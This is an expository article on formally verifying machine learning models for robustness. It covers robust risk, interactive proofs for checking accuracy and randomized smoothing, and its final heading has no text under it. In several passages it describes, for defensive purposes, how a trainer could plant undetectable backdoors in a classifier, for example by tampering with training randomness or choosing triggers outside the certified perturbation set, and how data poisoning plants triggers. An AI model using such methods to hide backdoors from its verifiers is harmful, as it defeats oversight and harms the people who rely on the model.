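# Formal verification of machine learning models for robustness

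## What it means to verify a learned model, and what a verifier may see

Formal verification means proving mathematically, by hand or with a program, that software has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to processors, compilers and flight software. Machine learning models are a newer subject, and a more difficult one because their numerical parameters, called weights, are fitted to examples by a training procedure rather than written by a programmer. Robustness means, roughly, that small or hostile changes to a model's input or training data don't change its behaviour.

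*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Snoogle reports a high accuracy, which the bank can check fairly easily by keeping back some applications with known outcomes, running the classifier on them and counting the errors.

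The bank learns very little about rare inputs from the count. Snoogle could have built the classifier so that a particular change in the last digits of the requested amount always produces an approval, and could then sell that change to customers who expect a refusal. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can hide such a mechanism from any efficient tester who only queries the model, and for some kinds of model even from one who reads the weights.

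### Why accuracy became the usual check

A sorting program has a complete specification, which is that the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. Given this specification, computer scientists can ask whether the program is correct on every input and how long it takes. Nobody has a comparable specification for creditworthiness or for what counts as a picture of a pedestrian. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual view that people turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing the outputs from the inputs.

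For learned models, the requirement changed from being right on every input to being right on most inputs of the kind that occur, and measures of efficiency came to include data and training as well as running time. In the Strachey Lecture *Privacy, Verification, Robustness* (2025), Goldwasser called accuracy the property that most people concentrate on, and the simplest to define once somebody has fixed a data distribution. An accuracy figure still needs a point of comparison. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. Whether that is a good price depends on how accurate other models could be on the same data.

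Some models have partial specifications. The neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft and selects one of five advisories. Its engineers could specify, for instance, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer. Such rules are much harder to find for photographs or loan files, because the inputs that matter are the realistic ones and, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, a realistic input usually has no precise mathematical definition. Specifiers therefore settle for small regions around known examples.

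That workaround is close to a definition of robustness, and it suits almost any domain. For example, an invisible change to each pixel does not remove a pedestrian from an image, however "pedestrian" is defined. This probably explains a split in the research. Learning theorists and cryptographers who speak of verifying a model have mostly meant verifying its accuracy. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying models, reports that formal methods researchers have concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness, which means that the model's label stays the same throughout a small region around a given input.

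### Standard risk and robust risk

Let *h* be the model and *D* the distribution from which examples (*x*, *y*) come, with *x* the input and *y* its correct label. The standard risk is the probability of an error on a fresh example:

Risk(*h*) = Pr[ *h*(*x*) ≠ *y* ]

Accuracy is one minus this number. To define robustness, somebody must first choose a perturbation set *U*(*x*), the changed versions of *x* that the claim covers. For images, a common choice, which Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, also use as their illustration, is every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small amount. The robust risk is then

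RobustRisk(*h*) = Pr[ *h*(*z*) ≠ *y* for at least one *z* in *U*(*x*) ]

In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) writes the same quantity as an expectation of a supremum, which is the average over examples of the worst case over perturbations. A *z* in *U*(*x*) that the model mislabels is an adversarial example. If *U*(*x*) contains only *x*, the two risks are equal.

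The standard and robust risks can also differ by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose the bank's classifier errs exactly when the requested amount, in whole dollars, ends in 417, and suppose the endings are evenly spread. The standard risk is 0.1%. If the perturbation set lets the amount move by up to $500 in either direction, every application has a neighbour that ends in 417, so the robust risk is 100%. A test on a thousand held-out applications would find one error on average, which wouldn't worry a bank.

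The definition assumes that *y* remains the correct label for every input in *U*(*x*). That is reasonable when the inputs differ by $500 on a mortgage, but not when they differ by $500 on a $600 loan. If the set is too wide, good models will fail verification, and if it is too narrow, it will leave out attacks that matter. Choosing the set is a human judgment, and a proof about the model cannot correct a bad choice.

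Robust risk is still an average over *D*. The difficulty is in telling, for each held-out application, whether some allowed change breaks the classifier. If the bank could do that, it could estimate the robust risk by counting, and it would need no more applications than it needs to estimate accuracy. Similar results hold for learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, up to constant factors, the number of training examples that suffices for ordinary learning in the worst case also suffices for robust learning, whatever the perturbation set. Montasser had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier for the case where some model in the class makes no robust errors.

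These theorems concern learning rather than checking, and both assume access to a procedure that finds the model with the fewest robust errors on the training data. For one of the claims about computing time, Montasser also explicitly requires that the robust loss can be evaluated efficiently. This is a demanding condition because a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels can have more than 10^964 variants if each pixel can move up to eight brightness levels up or down. The limiting factor is therefore the search around each example rather than the number of examples.

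### Testing, attacking, estimating, proving

Attack search is the most common way to probe the inner worst case. A program tries perturbations, often following the model's own gradients, until it finds one that changes the answer. A single adversarial example refutes a claim of local robustness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Hanneke and Shaeiri list many heuristic defences that stronger or better-adapted attacks later broke. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) concede in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that many countermeasures are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work.

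A statistical guarantee bounds an average, with a stated probability of being wrong. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that such guarantees can cover properties including accuracy, several measures of fairness and one version of robustness. To measure robustness, the auditor repeatedly draws an input and a permitted perturbation of it, and records how often the model's two answers differ. Couteau and colleagues state that this certifies average-case robustness and does not cover every permitted perturbation. In the example of the amounts ending in 417, random changes would alter the answer about twice in a thousand draws, so the auditor would report 99.8% robustness even though anyone who knows the trick can defeat the classifier every time.

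A proof has to cover every point in the set, including those that were never tested. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem for neural networks as a yes-or-no question. Given a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, does any input satisfy the condition and lead to an unsafe output? For local robustness, the condition is membership in *U*(*x*), and an unsafe output is any label other than *h*(*x*). A certificate is checkable evidence that no such input exists, not just a report that a search found none.

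A model can be locally robust everywhere without being useful, like a classifier that approves every application. Assessing robust risk therefore also requires correct labels. The usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model labels correctly and that the verifier has proved locally robust. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test applications correctly. An attack succeeds on 200 of those 900, and a verifier proves robustness for 500. Robust accuracy on this sample is then between 50% and 70%, with 200 applications undecided. Extending this result to all applicants requires statistical inference, so even a claim based on proofs usually includes an estimate.

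A verifier is a person or program that checks a claim and accepts it, rejects it or gives no answer. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that accepts nothing is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every claim of the kind it handles. When a network and its conditions consist of linear pieces, exact answers are possible in principle. In practice, many tools save time by computing outer bounds on the network's outputs. If everything within those bounds is safe, so is the network. Otherwise, the tool may leave the claim undecided.

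Completeness has a slightly different meaning in an interactive proof, where a prover who may be dishonest supplies the model and the evidence for a claim about it. It means that the verifier accepts an honest prover with high probability. Soundness must hold against every strategy a dishonest prover might use. Shafer adds the practical requirement that verification take fewer resources than learning, since a bank with the resources to repeat Snoogle's work would not need Snoogle.

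### Four threats and the claims they call for

In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of a course at MIT, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) list distribution shifts, adversarial examples and insider adversaries on a slide headed "Robustness to what?" Corrupted training data, which they mention elsewhere in the lecture, is a fourth threat.

**Small input perturbations.** The attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, and their examples include stop signs that a vision system misread as speed limit signs. The claim to verify against this attack is an upper bound on robust risk or, for a single decision, local robustness at that input.

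Distribution shift may involve no attacker. A recession changes who applies for loans, and the new applicants need not resemble small perturbations of the old ones, so a certificate of local robustness is of little use. The bank needs a bound on the risk under the new distribution. Couteau and colleagues give an inequality for real and synthetic test data that holds for any two distributions. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between them, then no error rate differs by more than τ either. The bound is far weaker for subgroups. When a group makes up at least a share β of the original distribution, with β larger than τ, its error rate can change by up to 2τ/(β − τ). If τ is 1% and β is 5%, that is a change of up to 50 percentage points. Establishing τ is a separate problem and may take a great deal of data.

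**Planted backdoors.** A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the output with a small change to the input. It is meant only for those with the key, unlike a natural adversarial example, which anyone may find. A sound proof of low robust risk would rule out a backdoor that works on most inputs, provided that the triggering changes lie inside *U*(*x*). But a trainer who knows which perturbation set the bank intends to certify can pick a trigger outside it. The bank therefore has reason to want a claim about where the model came from as well as how it behaves.

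In **data poisoning**, the attacker alters, adds or removes training examples, perhaps by feeding false repayment histories to the bank's data supplier. The useful claim is that the decision on this application would have been the same whatever an attacker did to at most *k* training examples. This claim is about the training procedure, so it covers every model that the procedure could have produced under such an attack, not just the finished one. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by putting a pattern into some training examples, then trigger it by presenting the same pattern to the deployed model.

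### What the verifier may see

Which of these claims a verifier can check depends on what the verifier has access to. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan ask whether verifiers have open-source access to the learning algorithm, whether they have historical data to check against, and in what formal sense anyone can verify a learned model at all. The bank has years of records, but it knows whether a customer repaid only if it granted the loan. Snoogle may also treat its algorithm as a trade secret.

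| The verifier sees | It can then check | It still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labelled data, with the model's answers | Accuracy on the distribution behind the data | Behaviour on rare inputs or after a shift |
| Training data | Signs of tampering; overlap with the test set | What the trainer did with the data |
| Answers to its own queries | Averages, and any specific error it finds | In general, the answers to queries it did not make |
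| Weights | Local robustness around chosen inputs, by proof | Which inputs will occur in use |
| Training code | Whether the method is the agreed one | Whether the trainer ran that code |
| Random choices | Whether a rerun gives the same model | Whether the trainer picked them fairly |
| Record of the training run | Whether code, data and random choices led to these weights | Whether the resulting model is any good |

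Couteau and colleagues treat data and queries as separate resources because their relative costs vary. Collecting a real loan file may be slow while running the model on it costs almost nothing, but for a chatbot whose answers need expert graders, queries may cost more than data. Queries also give less assurance when the owner hosts the model, because the owner can replace it after the audit. The audit's guarantee applies only to the model that answered the auditor, so a replacement needs a new audit.

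Black-box access means seeing only the model's answers to queries, and white-box access means seeing its full description, including its weights. Vassilev and colleagues use these terms for what an attacker knows, while Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what someone looking for a backdoor may inspect, which is the sense that matters for verification.

The row on random choices matters because training normally begins from random numbers, and a trainer can tamper with them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for certain kinds of model, a trainer can plant a backdoor this way while following the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. They name three remedies: the verifier supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it came from a fair source, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it jointly.

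A record of the training run can link these pieces. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a design in which the verifier knows the complete initial state of the training but trusts neither the program that trains the model nor the one that produces the proof, and the two may collude. Together they must output a public record that any verifier can check with little computation. Even a flawless record is evidence only of how the model was trained. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan write training as a function, Train(Data, Randomness) = *h*, and warn that computing it correctly does not imply that *h* is accurate or robust. Snoogle could train the loan classifier exactly as agreed, prove it, and still deliver a model that a small change to an application can fool.

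## Verifying accuracy from data: interactive proofs for machine learning

The bank can check Snoogle's accuracy figure by counting errors, and a short calculation shows how many applications that takes.

### How many examples an accuracy test needs

Suppose the bank draws *m* fresh applications independently from *D*, runs the model *h* on them and records the share it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that this share misses the true standard risk by more than a margin *a*:

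Pr[ |observed share − Risk(*h*)| > *a* ] ≤ 2e^(−2*ma*²)

A margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires *a* = 0.01 and a right-hand side of at most 0.05. Then *m* must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,444.4, so 18,445 applications are enough. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so a rule with one cutoff and a network with a trillion weights need the same number. Raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles that number, to 38,005, while halving the margin at 95% confidence quadruples it, to 73,778.

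The bound holds only if the model is fixed before the bank draws the applications. Couteau and colleagues therefore assume that the auditor collects the data after training, so the owner cannot have fitted the model to the test data. The bound also applies to only one model at a time. If the bank tries fifty models on the same applications and keeps the best, that model's score will tend to overstate its accuracy.

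Where labels or model runs are expensive, the bank can pass most of the work to Snoogle. In a protocol by Couteau and colleagues, the bank draws a sample and sends it to Snoogle, which reports the results, and the bank rechecks a few at random. Let *g* be the gap between claims the bank should accept and claims it should reject. The bank evaluates only about 1/*g* examples itself, though it still has to collect about 1/*g*². For a gap of one percentage point, that means roughly a hundred evaluations and ten thousand fresh examples, ignoring constant factors. They also proved that, unless the error rate is close to 0 or 1, no help from the owner can reduce the number of fresh examples.

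### Whether 15% is a good error rate

Whether the bank should buy depends on what other models could achieve, as in Shafer's example of the million-dollar model. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, make that comparison precise by fixing a class of models, for instance all networks of a certain shape. A model with a 15% error rate could be excellent for its class or very poor. Write Opt for the lowest standard risk that any model in the class can reach on *D*. The claim that *h* is nearly the best is then

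Risk(*h*) ≤ Opt + ε

The bank can estimate the left side by counting errors. The right side depends on every model in the class, including those nobody has trained. To defend a model with 15% error, Snoogle has to convince the bank that no model in the class has an error as low as, say, 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this task PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from examples. The verifier and the prover each draw examples and exchange messages, and at the end the verifier outputs a model or rejects. A class is PAC verifiable if some verifier and some honest prover meet two conditions for every distribution *D* and every choice of ε and δ:

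- **Completeness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier, after talking to the honest prover, outputs a model whose risk is at most Opt + ε.
- **Soundness.** Whatever prover it talks to, even one with unlimited computing power, the verifier with probability at least 1 − δ either rejects or outputs a model whose risk is at most Opt + ε.

Both the verifier and the honest prover must also be efficient. The definition does not depend on how Snoogle produced the model, so a proof that training ran as promised would not satisfy it.

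If the bank knows that Opt is zero, a nearly best model is just a model with low risk, which the bank can check by counting errors. Without that knowledge, the bank needs evidence that Opt is high.

For simple classes such evidence can be short. Suppose each applicant has a single credit score, and each rule in the class approves all scores above some cutoff. Snoogle names two groups: people with scores below 600 who repaid, and people with scores above 600 who defaulted. If each group makes up 14% of applicants, every cutoff has an error rate of at least 14%, because it either rejects everyone in the first group or approves everyone in the second. The bank can check the sizes of the two groups by sampling. It then knows that a 15% error rate is within one percentage point of the best any cutoff can achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of evidence a certificate of loss.

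### A protocol for intervals

More flexible classes need more evidence, and learning theory measures flexibility by VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *VizRec* (2018), a paper on statistically sound data exploration, illustrates this with intervals on a line. Rules that approve the scores in one interval can label two scores in all four possible ways. They cannot approve the outer two of three scores and reject the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. For rules that approve a union of *d* intervals, the VC dimension is 2*d*.

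Learning a model whose risk is within ε of the best in a class of VC dimension *d* takes on the order of *d*/ε² examples. Goldwasser and colleagues found a class, made of *d* cutoff rules side by side, for which a verifier needs only about √*d* examples at a fixed ε, but the accepted model could have twice the best possible risk, plus ε. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2026, first presented in 2023), Mutreja and Shafer removed the factor of two and extended the result to all unions of *d* intervals.

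In their protocol, the prover gives a coarse description of the whole distribution, and the verifier tests that description. For the bank, it would work as follows.

1. Snoogle divides the range of scores into about *d*/ε cells, each holding a share ε/*d* of the applicants, and sends a table of how many applicants in each cell repaid and how many defaulted. This table is the discretised distribution.
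2. The bank draws fresh applications and runs an identity test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a sample comes from a fully described distribution. If the table fails, the bank rejects.
3. If the table passes, the bank uses it to find a nearly best union of intervals.

The coarse table is enough because a union of *d* intervals has at most 2*d* endpoints, so at most 2*d* cells contain one. Together, these cells hold at most a 2ε fraction of the applicants. In every other cell, the rule gives all applicants the same answer, so the table determines how many of them the rule gets wrong. Slightly finer cells reduce the 2ε to ε.

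The identity test reduces the number of examples needed. Estimating a table of *k* entries takes on the order of *k*/ε² examples, but testing a table supplied by someone else takes only about √*k*/ε². With *k* = *d*/ε, the test takes about √*d*/ε^2.5 examples.

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that, for every class of VC dimension *d*, the verifier needs on the order of √*d*/ε² examples, even with a prover who knows the distribution perfectly. To see why, take *d* equally common inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the first case, the labels are fair coin flips, so no model has a risk below 50%. In the second, each input has a more likely label, with probability 50% plus ε, so the best model in the class has a risk of 50% minus ε. A dishonest prover in the second case can act exactly as an honest one would in the first, so the verifier has to tell the two cases apart from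 its own data.

An input that the bank sees only once doesn't help, because the bank doesn't know which label is more likely for that input. When the bank sees an input twice, the two labels agree with probability 1/2 + 2ε² instead of 1/2. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ repeated pairs, and *m* draws from *d* inputs produce about *m*²/(2*d*) of them, so the bank needs on the order of √*d*/ε² draws.

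The following figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the comparisons between rows mean anything.

| Task | Order of examples | With *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one model's risk | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Minimum for PAC verification, any class | √*d*/ε² | 10,000 |
| PAC verification of unions of intervals | √*d*/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Learn a nearly best model | *d*/ε² | 1,000,000 |
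| Honest prover's share in the interval protocol | *d*²/ε⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The last row complicates Mutreja and Shafer's suggestion that a gap between learning and verifying could support a commercial service that collects data, trains a model and proves its quality. By their bounds, the provider would use far more data to prove the model's quality than to train it. The bank also saves less data as it asks for more precision, and saves none once 1/ε reaches about *d*.

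### Where verification saves little

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of models for which a verifier needs almost as many examples as a learner. The models are chosen at random, and each labels half of a set of about *d*² inputs 0 and the other half 1. Suppose the correct label is always 1. Every model is then wrong on half the inputs, and the best model is the one whose wrongly labelled inputs come up least often. To recognise it, the verifier has to learn which inputs are common, and that takes on the order of *d* examples regardless of what the prover knows. Learning takes the same number, up to a logarithmic factor.

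This bound applies only to proper verification, in which the verifier must output a model from the class. Without this restriction, the verifier could output the rule that always answers 1, which is never wrong on this data. The √*d* limit holds with or without the restriction.

The interval protocol also depends on inputs that lie along a line. With many features, a table of the distribution becomes enormous, and testing it becomes impractical. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, recall that checking whether *n* yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(*n*/2) samples, which is about a billion for 60 features. They instead compare two distributions using only a limited family of yes-or-no tests, and ignore differences that none of these tests can detect. This suits PAC verification, because the bank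 cares about the distribution only as far as it affects the models in the class. They used this approach to derive protocols for disjoint unions of rectangles in several dimensions.

A prover can also help by having better access to correct labels than the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a prover who can ask for the correct label of any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. Their verifier runs a known learning algorithm and asks the prover for the labels the algorithm needs, but it arranges the requests so that it already knows some of the answers, and a prover who lies often will get one of those wrong. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) uses related methods for functions that depend on only *k* of their *n* input bits. When all inputs are equally likely, its verifier needs on the order of 2^*k* random examples,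 however large *n* is.

Gur and colleagues also showed that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover may be arbitrarily slow. This doesn't contradict the √*d* limit, because they assume that each input has one fixed label, whereas the proof of the limit relies on the same input getting different labels in different draws. Labels in credit data can vary in this way, since two applicants with identical files can have different outcomes.

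None of these classes is close to the neural networks that companies sell. The results establish that checking can take fewer resources than learning, but they don't give the bank a procedure it could use now on Snoogle's model.

### Two competing provers

Some of the difficulty comes from having only one prover, with nobody to contradict it. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the verifier two competing provers and assumes that at least one is honest. The verifier must choose the better of two models that it can only query, as when Snoogle and a rival each promote their own model.

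In the simplest version of the protocol, the verifier draws a sample and asks both provers for each model's answers and the correct labels. If the provers agree on everything, the verifier accepts what they report. If they disagree anywhere, one of them is lying, so the verifier directly checks one disputed value instead of thousands, and from then on believes the prover who had it right.

Canetti and colleagues were mainly interested in the case where both models are very accurate. If one model errs on one input in a million and the other on two, they disagree on at most three in a million, and a random sample will probably contain none of those inputs. The provers therefore help the verifier sample directly from the inputs on which the models disagree, using a sub-protocol that prevents a dishonest prover from skewing the selection. When all inputs are equally likely, the verifier needs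 only one query to the ground truth to obtain a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. For general distributions and measures of error, the factor is 3 + ε.

This suits Canetti and colleagues' example, in which researchers compare two models of protein interaction and checking any prediction requires a laboratory experiment. It suits the bank less well, because the bank knows its applicants only through samples, whereas the researchers can specify which proteins interest them. Canetti and colleagues proved that a verifier with only samples needs at least about 1/η of them to get within η of the better model's error rate. Provers without special knowledge of the models may also need time exponential in the length of the input. The protocol also only ranks the two models, and both could be bad.

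### Certificates that anyone can check

An interactive proof needs the prover to be online for every user. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replaced the interaction with a certificate that the provider publishes once, along with the model. Each user checks both against a modest sample of their own data.

The method covers statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the distribution, such as the average error or its gradient, and never individual examples. Each query may depend on earlier answers, so a learner who reuses the same data for *k* queries gradually overfits to it, and the best known methods need a number of examples that grows roughly as √*k*. The certificate is the list of answers. A user can replay a deterministic algorithm with these answers to recover all *k* queries, then check every answer on one fresh sample.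 Because the queries no longer depend on the user's data, the number of examples needed grows only as the logarithm of *k*. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking a million fixed averages to within one percentage point takes 87,522 examples at 95% confidence, less than five times as many as checking one.

The user learns that the model is as good, on the user's own distribution, as one that the same algorithm could have produced from a large sample of that distribution. Mutreja and Shafer introduced the comparison with an algorithm, instead of with the best model in a class, because many popular training methods are not guaranteed to get close to the best model.

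Ngo and Kim call their condition universal soundness, and it holds even if the provider trained on different data. A bank in a region with unusual applicants could therefore check Snoogle's certificate against its own records. If the applicants differ in ways that matter to the algorithm, the certificate should fail. An honest provider can count on acceptance only when its data distribution matches the bank's.

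The construction is weaker for algorithms that make random choices. It handles only a constant number of rounds of randomness, and its security proof treats a cryptographic hash function as perfectly random. Ngo and Kim showed that, for a broad family of protocols built on statistical queries, verifying a nearly best model takes a number of queries exponential in √*d*.

### What breaks with robust loss

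All of these methods require the verifier to be able to tell whether the model labeled a given example correctly. For robust risk, the loss on one example is 1 if the model mislabels any *z* in *U*(*x*), and 0 otherwise. The same 18,445 examples would be enough if the bank could observe this loss, but in general it can't.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, count the queries needed to check a model at a point *x*. One query shows whether the model mislabels *x*, but finding out whether some perturbation of *x* fools it may take many more. A successful attack shows that the robust loss at *x* is 1, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is 0, so *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) treats attack results as a lower bound on the worst case.

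If the bank counts every failed attack as a 0 anyway, a larger sample will give it a more precise estimate of how often that particular attack succeeds, but that rate may be far below the robust risk.

Ashtiani and colleagues proved that for some models no number of queries is enough. Their example is a class in which each model answers 1 at a single point *p* of the plane and 0 everywhere else. Its VC dimension is 1, which makes it about as simple as a class can be by the usual measure. The certifier must determine whether *p* lies within distance 1 of a given input *x*. Even if a million queries all return 0, *p* may be at a nearby point that the certifier didn't query, or far away. If the correct label is 0, the robust loss at *x* is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Allowing some imprecision in the radius doesn't help.

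Where the class has more structure, a few well-chosen queries can determine whether a model is robust at a given example. Suppose the model divides the plane along a straight line and *U*(*x*) is a diamond centred on *x*. If the line separates any part of the diamond from its centre, it also separates at least one corner. The certifier therefore needs five queries per example, one at the centre and four at the corners, and 92,225 queries would estimate the robust risk to within one percentage point. Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set of points a witness set.

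If *U*(*x*) is a disc instead, certification from queries becomes impossible, because the line can always cut off a sliver of the disc between the queried points. It becomes possible again if the certifier may report any figure between the robust risk for radius 1 and the robust risk for radius 1 + γ, where γ is the tolerance. The certifier can then query the corners of a polygon that fits between the two circles. For a tolerance of 1%, 23 corners are enough.

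Adding a prover does not remove the problem. Snoogle can prove that a model is fragile by revealing one adversarial example, but it can also make a fragile model look robust by withholding the examples it knows. A competing prover would help if it could find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but that requires solving the original search problem.

### Sampling with certified points

Sampling becomes useful again once the bank can soundly prove local robustness at individual points, whether from queries or from the weights. Suppose it draws 18,445 fresh applications and sorts them into three groups. In 60%, the model's label is correct and the certifier proves it robust. In 25%, the label is wrong or an attack succeeds. The remaining 15% are undecided.

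Each of the first two shares is an average of yes-or-no outcomes that the bank can observe. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, neither the certified share nor the failure share is more than one percentage point too high. The robust risk over the whole distribution therefore lies between 24% and 41%. The proofs cover only the sampled applications, but the sampling lets the bank extend their result to applicants it has never seen.

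More data will shrink the one-point margins, but shrinking the undecided 15% will take a stronger certifier or a stronger attack. According to *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, deciding every case exactly is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, so researchers turned to faster certifiers that fail to certify some robust points.

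Without correct labels for these applications, the bank could still estimate how often the model's answer changes within *U*(*x*), but it couldn't calculate the robust risk from that figure and a known error rate alone. If the model is wrong on 10% of applications and unstable on 20%, the robust risk is anywhere from 20% to 30%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Ashtiani and colleagues gave a small example with two data distributions. Each model in a class has the same error rate and the same instability on both distributions, but the model with the lowest robust risk differs between them.

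The running time now depends on the certifier. If each proof takes a minute on one machine, 18,445 proofs take almost thirteen days. With 500 examples the bank would finish in just over eight hours, but its margins of error would widen from one percentage point to about six.

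## Certifying robustness from queries alone: randomized smoothing

A bank that can only query Snoogle's classifier generally can't prove it locally robust, because a wrong answer may lie between the points it tried. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) instead certifies a new classifier that the bank builds from Snoogle's. To classify an input, the bank makes many copies, adds random noise to each, queries Snoogle's classifier on them and takes the most common answer. Two earlier papers had proposed the same operation with weaker guarantees.

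Write *f* for the original model and ε for Gaussian noise that has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed model is

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest Pr[ *f*(*x* + ε) = *c* ]

If the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of $500 to the amount, the classifier that errs only on amounts ending in 417 will err on only about one noisy copy in a thousand, and the other 999 will outvote it. Smoothing also handles the example that Ashtiani and colleagues used to show that queries can't certify every model. Their model outputs 1 at a single point of the plane and 0 everywhere else. A noisy copy of an input has zero probability of landing exactly on that point, so the smoothed model outputs 0 everywhere.

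### Why the vote is stable

Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives the winning answer, A, on a noisy copy of *x*. If *p* is above one half, the smoothed model answers A at every point closer to *x* than

*R* = σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Cohen and colleagues prove the two-class case as follows.

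1. An attacker moves the input by a distance *r*. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it and keeps its shape, so for small *r* the old and new clouds largely overlap.
2. The certifier knows only that *f* answers A on a share *p* of the old cloud. Among all models consistent with that, it looks for the one that answers A least often on the new cloud.
3. This worst model answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and the attacker moves towards the boundary. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, shows that no other model does worse.
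4. The problem now has one dimension. The boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*, and the move uses up *r* of that distance. The share of A answers on the new cloud is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when *r* is less than *R*.

The argument doesn't depend on how *f* works, so it applies to a network of any size, or a network with other software in front of it. With more than two classes, the certifier can count all the losing answers as one class, though this sometimes gives a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without further knowledge of *f*, since *f* could be the worst model in step 3.

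### How much a radius covers

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99. Then *R* is about 1.16. Within this distance, an attacker can turn one value from black to white, or change 100 values by about 30 of the 255 grey levels each. If the attacker equally changes all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each can change by only about 0.003, or less than one grey level.

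Smoothing is therefore a poor fit for perturbation sets that let every pixel change a little. Covering a change of eight grey levels in every value would require a radius of about 12.2. Even if the classifier gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white, which would leave hardly any image recognizable.

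### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to count how often that class wins. It then computes a lower bound on *p* from the count, with 99.9% confidence, and puts that bound into the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

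If 9,900 of 10,000 copies receive the winning answer, the lower bound is about 0.9865, and the radius for σ = 0.5 falls from 1.16 to 1.11. With 990 of 1,000 copies, the radius falls to 0.99.

The number of queries also limits the certified radius. Even if all *n* copies receive the same answer, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/*n*), which keeps the radius below about 2.5σ for 1,000 queries, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. A tenfold increase in queries therefore adds little to the certified radius, even for a model that gives the same answer everywhere and so has an infinite true radius.

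Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false because of an unlucky sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method that certifies from the weights, argues that this risk rules out smoothing where security is critical. The objection seems weaker than it sounds, because when all the copies agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many queries for the same radius. The paper's other objection, that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of queries per image, is harder to answer.

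### What the certificate leaves out

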